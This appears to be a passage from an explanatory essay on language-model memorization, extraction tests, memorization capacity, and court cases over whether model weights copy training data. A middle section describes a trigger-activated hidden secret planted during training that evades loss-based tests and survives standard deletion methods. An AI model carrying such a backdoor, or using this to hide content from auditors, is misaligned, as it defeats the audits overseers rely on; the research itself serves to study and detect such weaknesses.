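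Fine-tuning can teach a model the target text if the fine-tuning data includes that text or near-copies of it. Experiments in 2025 showed that models can learn to complete a passage even from altered copies. Fine-tuning on other books by the same author is a less clear case, because books in a series may share phrases, names and summaries of earlier events.

Liu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data in a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on simple machine-written stories gave only a small gain in coverage and almost no long runs, so learning to expand summaries was not enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that the new data has to resemble the original training data to revive what the model learned from it. This is plausible, but the synthetic stories also differ from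 novels in style and difficulty, and the comparison covers only one test book.

Llama 3.1 405B provides a more direct check, because Meta released both the base model and a version trained to follow instructions.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the test books |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0%, with runs of up to 2,680 words |
| After instruction training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

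The base model could produce the books before anyone fine-tuned it on Murakami, so in this case fine-tuning restored earlier recall. A tester who had only the instruction-trained version would have seen coverage close to that of GPT-4o before fine-tuning and might have concluded that the model held little of the books.

The experiment also shows that a test can miss text if it compares each output only with the expected passage. Of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words, 39.9 percent came from a different passage of the book than the one in the summary. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice that it had been reciting a named book, so its scores partly reflect Google's output filter, which keeps text from reaching the user but doesn't remove it from the weights.

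### When scores and extraction disagree

Since prompts can fail, a tester might rely on the probabilities that the model gives to a text. Che and colleagues prove that local scores, which depend only on the model's predictions along the text itself, can disagree completely with extraction. The most common local score is the loss, which is low when the model gives each next token a high probability.

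The theorem's first construction gives a text a high score although nobody can extract it. A secret of L random tokens follows a public prefix. At each step after the prefix, the model allows exactly k next tokens, each with probability 1/k. If the tokens so far match the secret, one of the k is the correct next token and the others are random decoys. Otherwise, all k are random. With k = 2 and L = 3, the model allows eight continuations. One is the secret, but all eight have probability 1/8 and nothing in the model distinguishes the secret from the other seven.

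A model trained with the secret gives each correct token a probability of 1/k. A model trained without it gives the correct token an average probability of 1/v, where v is the size of the vocabulary. The difference,

1/k − 1/v,

is the secret's counterfactual memorization score. For k = 2 and v = 32,000, it is almost exactly one half, which is a strong sign of memorization. But an attacker who may name m candidates for the secret succeeds with probability at most

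m × k^(−L).

For k = 2, L = 50 and m = 1, this probability is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion. With a million candidates, it rises only to about one in a billion.

This bound holds even for an attacker who has the full weights, unlimited computing power and any number of queries. Given the whole model, each of the 2⁵⁰ allowed continuations is equally likely to be the secret, so prompting misses nothing that another method could find. A random 50-token secret contains about 748 bits. The score is high because the model has learned 93 percent of that information, and extraction fails because the remaining 50 bits are not in the weights.

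The limit is on the number of candidates, so it matters whether the attacker can check them. Someone with a short hash of the secret, like the storage customer in Dodis and colleagues' scheme, could test all the allowed continuations in about 13 days at a billion checks per second.

The construction is also fragile, because if the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.51 and its decoy 0.49, greedy decoding would recover the secret in 50 steps. Che and colleagues trained a 410-million-weight Pythia model on data of this kind, with 256 allowed continuations for each secret. A loss test separated the secrets perfectly from unseen text, but greedy decoding failed to recover them. A list of 16 candidates contained the secret in one case out of 16, which matches the theoretical limit of 6.25 percent, though one success is too few for a precise estimate. Whether ordinary training ever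 produces this pattern is unknown.

In the reverse construction, a secret trigger makes the model produce the whole text, but when given the text's own words, the model behaves exactly like one that never saw it. Counterfactual memorization is therefore exactly zero under every local score, even if the tester can see all the probabilities those scores use. An attacker who knows the trigger can extract the text with one query and ordinary access to the model's output. A test of the model's behaviour on other inputs could detect the text, but the tester would have to know which inputs to try. The result assumes that a dishonest party controls the training run. Someone who can only add documents to another company's training data can't guarantee this behaviour.

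Che and colleagues tested this reverse case on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two models with more than a billion weights each. After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger brought out the secret in at least 98 percent of attempts, while the text's own prefix brought it out in essentially none. The local scores fall to zero in the theorem, but they stayed above zero in these models. For two-token secrets, they were 8 times lower in Pythia and 19 times lower in Qwen than when the researchers inserted the secret openly. For twelve-token secrets, they were only about 2 times lower.

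At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the strongest of the common tests for whether a text was in the training data found 8 to 23 percent of secrets that were one or two tokens long, but 94 to 98 percent of those with 16 tokens. LiRA, a test that needs more computation because it trains comparison models, detected the secrets at every length. It fell to chance only when the researchers left the model unchanged and had the software around it supply the secret, so that the service held the text but the weights did not. For fine-tuned models, then, the secrets that loss-based tests missed were mostly short, whereas prompting with the text's own prefix failed at every length.

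The same weakness affects checks on whether a company has deleted a text from a model. Che and colleagues planted two secrets in both Pythia and Qwen, one openly and one behind a trigger. They then applied two standard deletion methods to each model until a check for verbatim memorization no longer detected either secret. With the more careful method, recovery of the open secret from its prefix fell from 92 to 2 percent in Pythia and from 83 to 12 percent in Qwen. The trigger still recovered the other secret every time in three of the four combinations of model and method, and 81 percent of the time in the fourth.

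## Does recovering a text show that a copy is stored?

An extractor shows that someone could compute a file from whatever a server keeps, which may look nothing like the file. Juels and Kaliski allow for this when they describe the aim of a proof of retrievability as proving knowledge of the file F "or information from which F can be recovered".

Suppose a game studio creates a 2-gigabyte landscape file with a public pseudorandom generator. This program expands a short random string, called a seed, into a long string that looks random. The seed here has 128 bits. The studio uploads the file unencrypted, and the server's operator learns the seed. The server can then delete the file, which fills 134 million 128-bit blocks, and keep only the seed, which fills one. At each audit it regenerates the file, computes its answer, and deletes the file again.

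This server answers every keyed-hash check correctly. It also passes every audit in Anthoine and colleagues' protocol, a full POR in which the server multiplies the unencrypted file by a random list of numbers. The extractor recovers the file from the server's answers, as the definition requires, and the studio can download it at any time. The inequality of Paterson and colleagues permits this. Anyone who has the generator needs only 128 bits to specify the file, so the server's answers don't need to carry more information than that.

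In the sentinel scheme, the customer encrypts and shuffles the file with a key that the server lacks, so the seed doesn't help the server. It has to keep nearly all of a 2.3-gigabyte encoded file. Two PORs can therefore guarantee recovery of the same file even though one lets the server keep 16 bytes and the other makes it keep nearly 2.3 gigabytes.

### Proving that a server uses the space

Golle, Jarecki and Mironov (2002), in *Cryptographic Primitives Enforcing Communication and Storage Complexity*, sought the opposite guarantee by designing functions that nobody can evaluate on a random input without using a lot of storage or a lot of communication. They had in mind parties who are selfish with their resources but not malicious, such as members of a peer-to-peer network who promise disk space but would rather not give it up.

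One of their tools is a storage-enforcing commitment scheme. Juels and Kaliski explain that it lets a server show that it is using at least as much space as the file would take up. However, the server may be storing something else in that space.

| What the server keeps | Can the customer recover the file? | Does the server use 2 gigabytes? |
|---|---|---|
| The file | Yes | Yes |
| The seed | Yes | No |
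| 2 gigabytes of unrelated random data | No | Yes |

A customer who wants both guarantees needs a file that the server can't regenerate, which they can get by encrypting the file first. Without encryption, timing the server's answers might still reveal that it is regenerating the file, if that takes longer than reading it from disk.

Timing doesn't show whether a language model has stored a copy of a text, because the model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is reciting a poem or writing a new one.

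### When regenerating a text amounts to storing it

The seed can replace the landscape file only because the studio made the file from a seed, and novels aren't made that way. A generator with a 128-bit seed has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, whereas a novel of 100,000 tokens contains roughly 300,000 bits, at 3 bits per token. The chance that any seed produces a given novel is practically zero. A program that prints the novel in response to a short prompt must therefore contain most of those 300,000 bits in some form. People already say that a compressed file stores a document, so it would be odd not to say that this program stores the novel.

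A model may be able to reproduce text that follows from a rule without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that can do arithmetic could compute those 31 digits. So recovering a text is evidence of storage only to the extent that the text could not have been derived from something shorter.

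### How much the weights can hold

A disk stores each file in its own place. Training a model adjusts any weight that contributed to a wrong prediction, so one weight may help produce many texts, and no index records which ones.

Ordinary data can be spread out in this way too. Suppose a disk holds a file, 0110, and the string 1010, which is the exclusive-or of that file with a second file, 1100. The second file appears nowhere on the disk, and neither string alone gives any information about it, but the exclusive-or of the two strings recovers it exactly. A POR would count both files as held, because its definition depends on what can be computed from the disk.

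Since nobody can locate the stored text in a model, researchers have measured how much a model can store in total. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random text, which has no patterns to generalize from.

1. They built datasets of sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token contains 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704.
2. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps each.
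3. They counted the bits by which each trained model improved on random guessing. A sequence that the model could encode in 100 bits, for example, counted as 604 memorized bits.
4. They added up the memorized bits and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing. They took the highest total as the model's capacity.

Memorization in a model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight. That total equals the information in about 36,000 of the sequences. Across sixteen model sizes, the average was 3.51 bits per weight for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage per weight raised capacity by only about 9 percent. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

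Other experimental designs give different numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the result with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which they derived from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and got about 0.8. Capacity per weight evidently depends on what the model has to learn, and the estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

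Even so, they bear on the argument that a model is too small to contain its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text, which is still ample room for particular books. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 70B could memorize about 250 billion bits. The first *Harry Potter* book, which Cooper and colleagues recovered from that model almost perfectly, has about 77,000 words and contains roughly 300,000 bits, so it would take up about one part in 800,000 of the capacity. This assumes that the rate holds for a model thousands of times larger than any in the experiment.

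A capacity figure does not show which texts a model holds or whether anyone could extract them. In Che and colleagues' construction, a model learns 93 percent of the information in a secret text. All of that would count towards the model's capacity, although nobody can extract the secret.

### The argument that a model is a copy

In copyright law, responsibility can depend on whether a model contains a work or only helps to produce one. If the weights are a copy, the company that distributes them may be responsible for it, whatever users type. If the copying happens only when the model outputs the text, more of the responsibility may fall on the person who wrote the prompt.

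Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that a model's weights can be a copy of training data. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means, including methods that nobody has found yet.

The legal argument relies on the US Copyright Act, which defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Under this functional definition, a film on a solid-state drive is a copy even at lower resolution and in a new file format, although nobody can see the film by looking at the chips. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, partly because nobody reads them by eye. Congress brought the rolls under copyright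 the next year. The current Act also covers methods of fixing a work that are "now known or later developed".

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains newspaper articles by applying it to a toothpick. If you measure the toothpick's length precisely enough, choose a suitable unit, and translate the digits into English, you can find any article you like. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the article comes from the person choosing the unit. A program that repeats its prompt can also produce any article without having memorized anything.

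Counting bits supports their reply. The length of a toothpick, measured to the width of an atom, carries about 29 bits, while a 1,000-word article contains around 4,000. The remaining bits have to come from the choice of unit and translation. By contrast, when a model continues an article for hundreds of words from its opening sentence, the prompt supplies very little of the information.

In a lawsuit brought by music publishers, Anthropic stated that its model stores numerical parameters that represent statistical correlations, "not the texts of the training data". This is a fair description of most learning, and Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that much of what a model does is generalization. But describing the storage format doesn't settle whether a text can be recovered, since an MP3 file also contains numbers that don't resemble a song, and the song can still be played from them.

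Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that a model is harder to search than a folder of files. A computer can list the JPEG images in a folder and open any of them by a fixed procedure, with no further information from the user. Nobody can list the texts in a model, and someone who suspects that a text is there may not know which prompt would produce it. But they think this difference is irrelevant to whether a copy exists, since the Act does not require a copy to be easy to find.

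US law also lets courts impound both infringing copies and the articles used to make them, such as plates, moulds and film negatives. One could argue that a model is one of these articles rather than a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a negative or a master tape is itself a copy, and that a court would hardly excuse someone for selling negatives instead of prints.

Their definition has a weakness that the cryptographic ones avoid, because "possible to reconstruct" sets no limit on effort or outside help. Someone has to supply part of the information in an improbable passage to pick it out of a model's possible continuations. Cooper and Grimmelmann's reply to Cowen implies that such help counts against the claim, but they don't say how much is too much.

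The tests researchers use also don't match the legal threshold for copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that one US court found the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe, while another held that a longer advertising phrase had no protection. A 50-token match may therefore contain nothing that copyright protects, while a much shorter match may infringe. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) likewise finds substantial ambiguity in how memorization relates to copying in the legal sense.

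### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour in November 2025, in a judgment published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). It held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under German copyright law.

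The finding rested on extraction. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus and verses. They used the chatbot with GPT-4 and custom assistants based on GPT-4o, which they had told to act as experts in song lyrics. The chatbot did not search the web, so it could not have fetched the words from elsewhere. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics.

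OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data, and that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and setting up the custom assistants. To show how easily a user can steer a chatbot, it submitted a prompt made of thirteen small puzzles, such as a missing word or six times six, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The Munich court thought this example supported GEMA, whose plain questions were nothing like it. Measured in bits, the puzzles supply nearly every word of the output, so the example shows nothing about the model's memory, whereas a song title supplies almost none of the lyrics.

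Citing Cooper and Grimmelmann, the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. It did not use a matched control, such as a song released after the models' training. Its inference still seems sound when a model known to have trained on the lyrics produces recognizable verses from a title. The evidence is weaker on how much of each song the models held. The chatbot's versions differed from the originals, yet the court wrote that the models had taken over the lyrics completely.

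The court applied a functional legal test much like Cooper and Grimmelmann's. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the senses, directly or with the help of devices. The court held that a model meets this test if it can generate probable token sequences that recognizably reproduce the lyrics. It compared the weights to MP3 files, which discard part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that scatters an image's information across the file. GEMA did not have to identify a separate block of data for each song, and the court left open how memorization works inside the model.

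The court added that a reproduction can exist even if making the work perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. Juels and Kaliski's extractor may similarly work from a dump of the server's memory. The court set no limit on the effort involved and didn't need to, because simple questions had been enough to recover the text.

The ruling is not final. In mid-2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells' page *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) points to a related case, C-250/25, before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

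Companies can also infringe through copies they make before or during training, regardless of what remains in the weights afterwards. In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered the music-generation company Suno to stop reproducing five songs and the chorus of a sixth for model training.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about a different kind of model. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. During the trial Getty dropped its claims about copying in training and in the model's outputs. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom.

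The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. In her view, the weights were the product of patterns learned in training.

Extraction played almost no part in this finding, because Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs. It argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it had involved copying, whatever the finished model contained. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* notes that the London court relied on technical experts, while the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research. Only the Munich court had evidence that particular works could be recovered, so the two courts differed less over whether a model can hold a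 copy than their results suggest.

Stable Diffusion can memorize some images. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe a case in which prompting the model with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-exact copy of a training photograph of her. A general description of how such models learn therefore can't establish that their weights contain no copies, though this example doesn't show that the model held any of Getty's photographs. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

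## Does recovering a text show that the model knows what it says?

A solid-state drive can hold a copy of a film but can't answer questions about the plot. Juels and Kaliski point out that in a proof of retrievability, unlike a proof of knowledge, neither the prover nor the verifier needs to know the file. In their sentinel scheme, the server stores encrypted blocks and has no key, while the customer has the key but may have deleted the file after uploading it. The server can pass every audit even though the server's owner can't tell what the file contains.

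Holding a string is therefore different from holding the information in it, and both are different from being able to use that information. The server holds the encrypted string but can't recover the information without the key. If the customer uploaded the accounts unencrypted, the server would hold the information too, but a program that only returns blocks still couldn't answer a question about last year's profit.

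Extraction shows that a system holds a string. A language model that recites Dana Reyes's web page may still be unable to name a plumber in Leith.

### Reciting without answering

When a model is trained on web pages, it is hard to tell whether it answers a question using a biography it read or a similar question it saw in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using biographies of invented people.

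1. They generated 100,000 people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined a sixth fact, the city of work.
2. They wrote one biography per person, with one sentence per fact, always in the same order. They drew each sentence from about 50 templates.
3. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies. Given the text before each fact, it predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99 percent of the time.
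4. They fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
5. They asked the same questions about the other half, counting only exact answers. The model had seen these people's biographies but no questions about them.

The model answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 0 percent given in the paper's abstract. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and got 33 percent of them right. Some of the other correct answers need no knowledge of the person, since answering "New York" every time would get 13.7 percent of the work cities right. The model had learned how to answer questions, since fine-tuning brought it to near-perfect answers about the first half of the people. A larger model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

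Changing the biographies made a great difference.

| Biographies per person in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). They took the hidden states just before each of the six facts in each biography and trained probes to predict all six facts from each point.

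In the model trained on single biographies, a probe predicted the employer correctly about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly from the first position tested, when the model had processed little more than the person's name. The first model had evidently tied the employer to everything that came before it in the biography, including the birth date and the university, while the second had tied it to the person's name, which is all that a question provides.

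The wrong answers don't show that the employer is missing from the first model's weights. A program could presumably prompt that model with the person's name, let it recite the whole biography and pick out the employer. Similarly, a storage customer might download an archive to look up one figure.

The failure also depends on the rest of the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy for the people with a single biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their biographies had not changed. The web describes many people in many ways, so models trained on it should do much better than the model that scored 9.7 percent.

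Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found a milder version of the effect in Llama and Gemma models. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary web text mixed with a small share of documents about invented events, then asked multiple-choice questions about the events. News stories, blog posts and other varied documents improved the answers most. Structured lists of the same facts improved them least, although the models had memorized most of the lists. There were far fewer lists than other documents, so the models trained on each list more often, and the experiment can't separate the effects of varied wording and repetition.

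### Encoding and recall in larger models

The closest test on large commercial models is in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) questioned 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

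- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that supply the article's text up to the fact. One asks the model to complete the sentence, and the other asks a question.
- A model **knows** a fact if it passes all four questions asked without the article. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

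The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when answering directly and 11 to 12 percent even when they could first write out intermediate reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model passed each test with probability 92 percent, independently of the others. It would encode 99.4 percent of the facts and know only 71.6 percent, even though all the questions were equally hard. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller than this, but the two percentages still can't simply be subtracted.

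Comparisons between groups of facts are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed articles and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of those from the most-viewed articles but only 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed. Most models also did worse on reverse questions, which ask for the band instead of the club, but these were no harder when the question came with four possible answers.

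With thinking, models designed for it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts they did not encode. The difference would probably be smaller if thinking mainly helped the models work out or guess answers.

### Facts that a model never states

A string test can also miss what a model knows, since a model may have learned a fact without being able to recite any page that states it. It may even fail to state the fact at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined such hidden knowledge by asking how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For a question q, let A be a set of correct answers and B a set of plausible wrong ones. If S(q, a) is the score of answer a, the model's knowledge of the answer is

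K = (number of pairs with a in A, b in B and S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| × |B|).

An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, while an internal score may use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

For example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had to say which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by generation probability put "BMW" first, with 0.761, and ordered only three pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. Ranking them by the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether each answer was true gave 5/8. A probe of the hidden states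 ordered all eight pairs correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, graded them with another language model, and added the true answer if it had not appeared. They trained the probe on other questions. The probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best external score, with gaps ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would be a gap of 40 percent.

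For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An extraction test with a budget of 1,000 queries would count these facts as absent.

However, picking an answer from a list takes less information than producing it. In the Volvo example, a random ranking of the six candidates would put both correct answers on top one time in 15, so ranking them correctly takes about 4 bits. Naming one manufacturer out of a thousand takes about 10. The researchers also added the true answer to the list when it was not among the samples. But the wrong candidates were plausible answers according to the model, so choosing from this list was harder than choosing from a random one.

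Later work suggests caution about what probes show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions very well, but most of that information was also in the output probabilities, because the model gave "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without using the hidden states.

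A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, since K depends only on the order of the scores. A result from Villuri and colleagues is more relevant. When models had to write conclusions themselves, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted which conclusions were correct as well as or better than hidden states did. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities, which doesn't rule out that the probe learned what correct answers tend to look like.

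Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes of another model's hidden states mostly did about as well as probes of the model's own, probably because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. When one model was right and the other wrong, probes of the model's own hidden states did about 5 percent better on factual questions but no better in mathematics. Some of the information these probes use is therefore specific to each model, but much of their success may come from recognizing easy questions.

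*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that doesn't rely on probes. It compares models with their reasoning switched on and off, so the weights are the same in both cases. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning consistently increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The questions mostly asked for a single fact, so there was little to work out.

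Part of the gain did not depend on what the reasoning said. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent. Most of the rest came from related facts the model recalled while reasoning. Giving it a short list of these facts, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the benefit. The method can also mislead, because reasoning that contained invented facts more often ended in a wrong answer.

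### Why strings are easier to test than facts

The string is fixed before the test begins, and a program can check whether an output matches it exactly, so the probability that the model generates it has a definite value. A fact can be worded in many ways, so the probability that the model states it is a sum over all those wordings, which nobody can list in full.

A string test on the biographies measures wording as well as facts. A person's six facts contain about 47 bits, with the birth date being one of 67,200 possibilities and the employer one of 263. The choice of sentence templates adds about 34 more. A model needs all 81 bits to recite the biography from the person's name, but only the 47 bits of facts to answer every question. If it had learned only the facts, a test for the exact text would not detect them.

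Near-verbatim matching doesn't fix this, because it measures how much the wording differs. A copy of Dana's page that gives her number as 555-6788 would pass, because it is only one digit off. "You can reach her on 555-6789" would fail, though it gives the correct number, which is all a caller needs.

A language model can instead grade answers by meaning. This is fairly reliable for short answers, since graders from two companies agreed 98.2 percent of the time in Calderon and colleagues' study. But a match in meaning is weaker evidence of the source than a match in wording. Several hundred words that match a novel almost exactly must have come from the novel or a copy of it, while a correct answer about the plot could have come from a review.

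Testing with questions also allows false positives that recovering long strings rules out. A correct choice among four options provides only 2 bits of evidence, compared with roughly 150 for a 50-token passage, so a tester needs many questions for equally strong evidence. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about events after the release of OLMo 2 and removed every question that any of three versions of the model had answered correctly in open-ended form. The largest version still chose the right option about 44 percent of the time.

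*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that models give more correct answers when they can output only names from a list of possible entities. This may bring out facts that ordinary decoding misses, but the list also supplies part of each answer.

Training can raise a model's scores on factual questions without teaching it the facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events, and accuracy rose nearly as much on questions about invented events left out of training as on questions about events in the documents. They had removed questions that a strong model could answer without the documents. Training on ordinary web text alone did not help, so the models had evidently learned something general about the invented documents, such as their style. A tester who asked only about events in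 the training data would have credited the models with far more facts than they had learned. Questions about comparable unseen facts therefore serve the same purpose as matched controls for strings.

Thinking further complicates the test, because a model may derive an answer that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues exclude thinking when they test whether a model encodes a fact, and allow it when they test whether a model knows one. Both choices are reasonable, but they test different things, so the result depends on which one the tester picks.

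Extraction definitions also depend on the procedure used, though their target is clearer. Cooper and colleagues write that a valid claim is always relative to a specific extraction procedure and a baseline. A successful extraction shows that a specified procedure recovers a particular string from a system. It takes a separate test to show whether the system can answer a question about the string.
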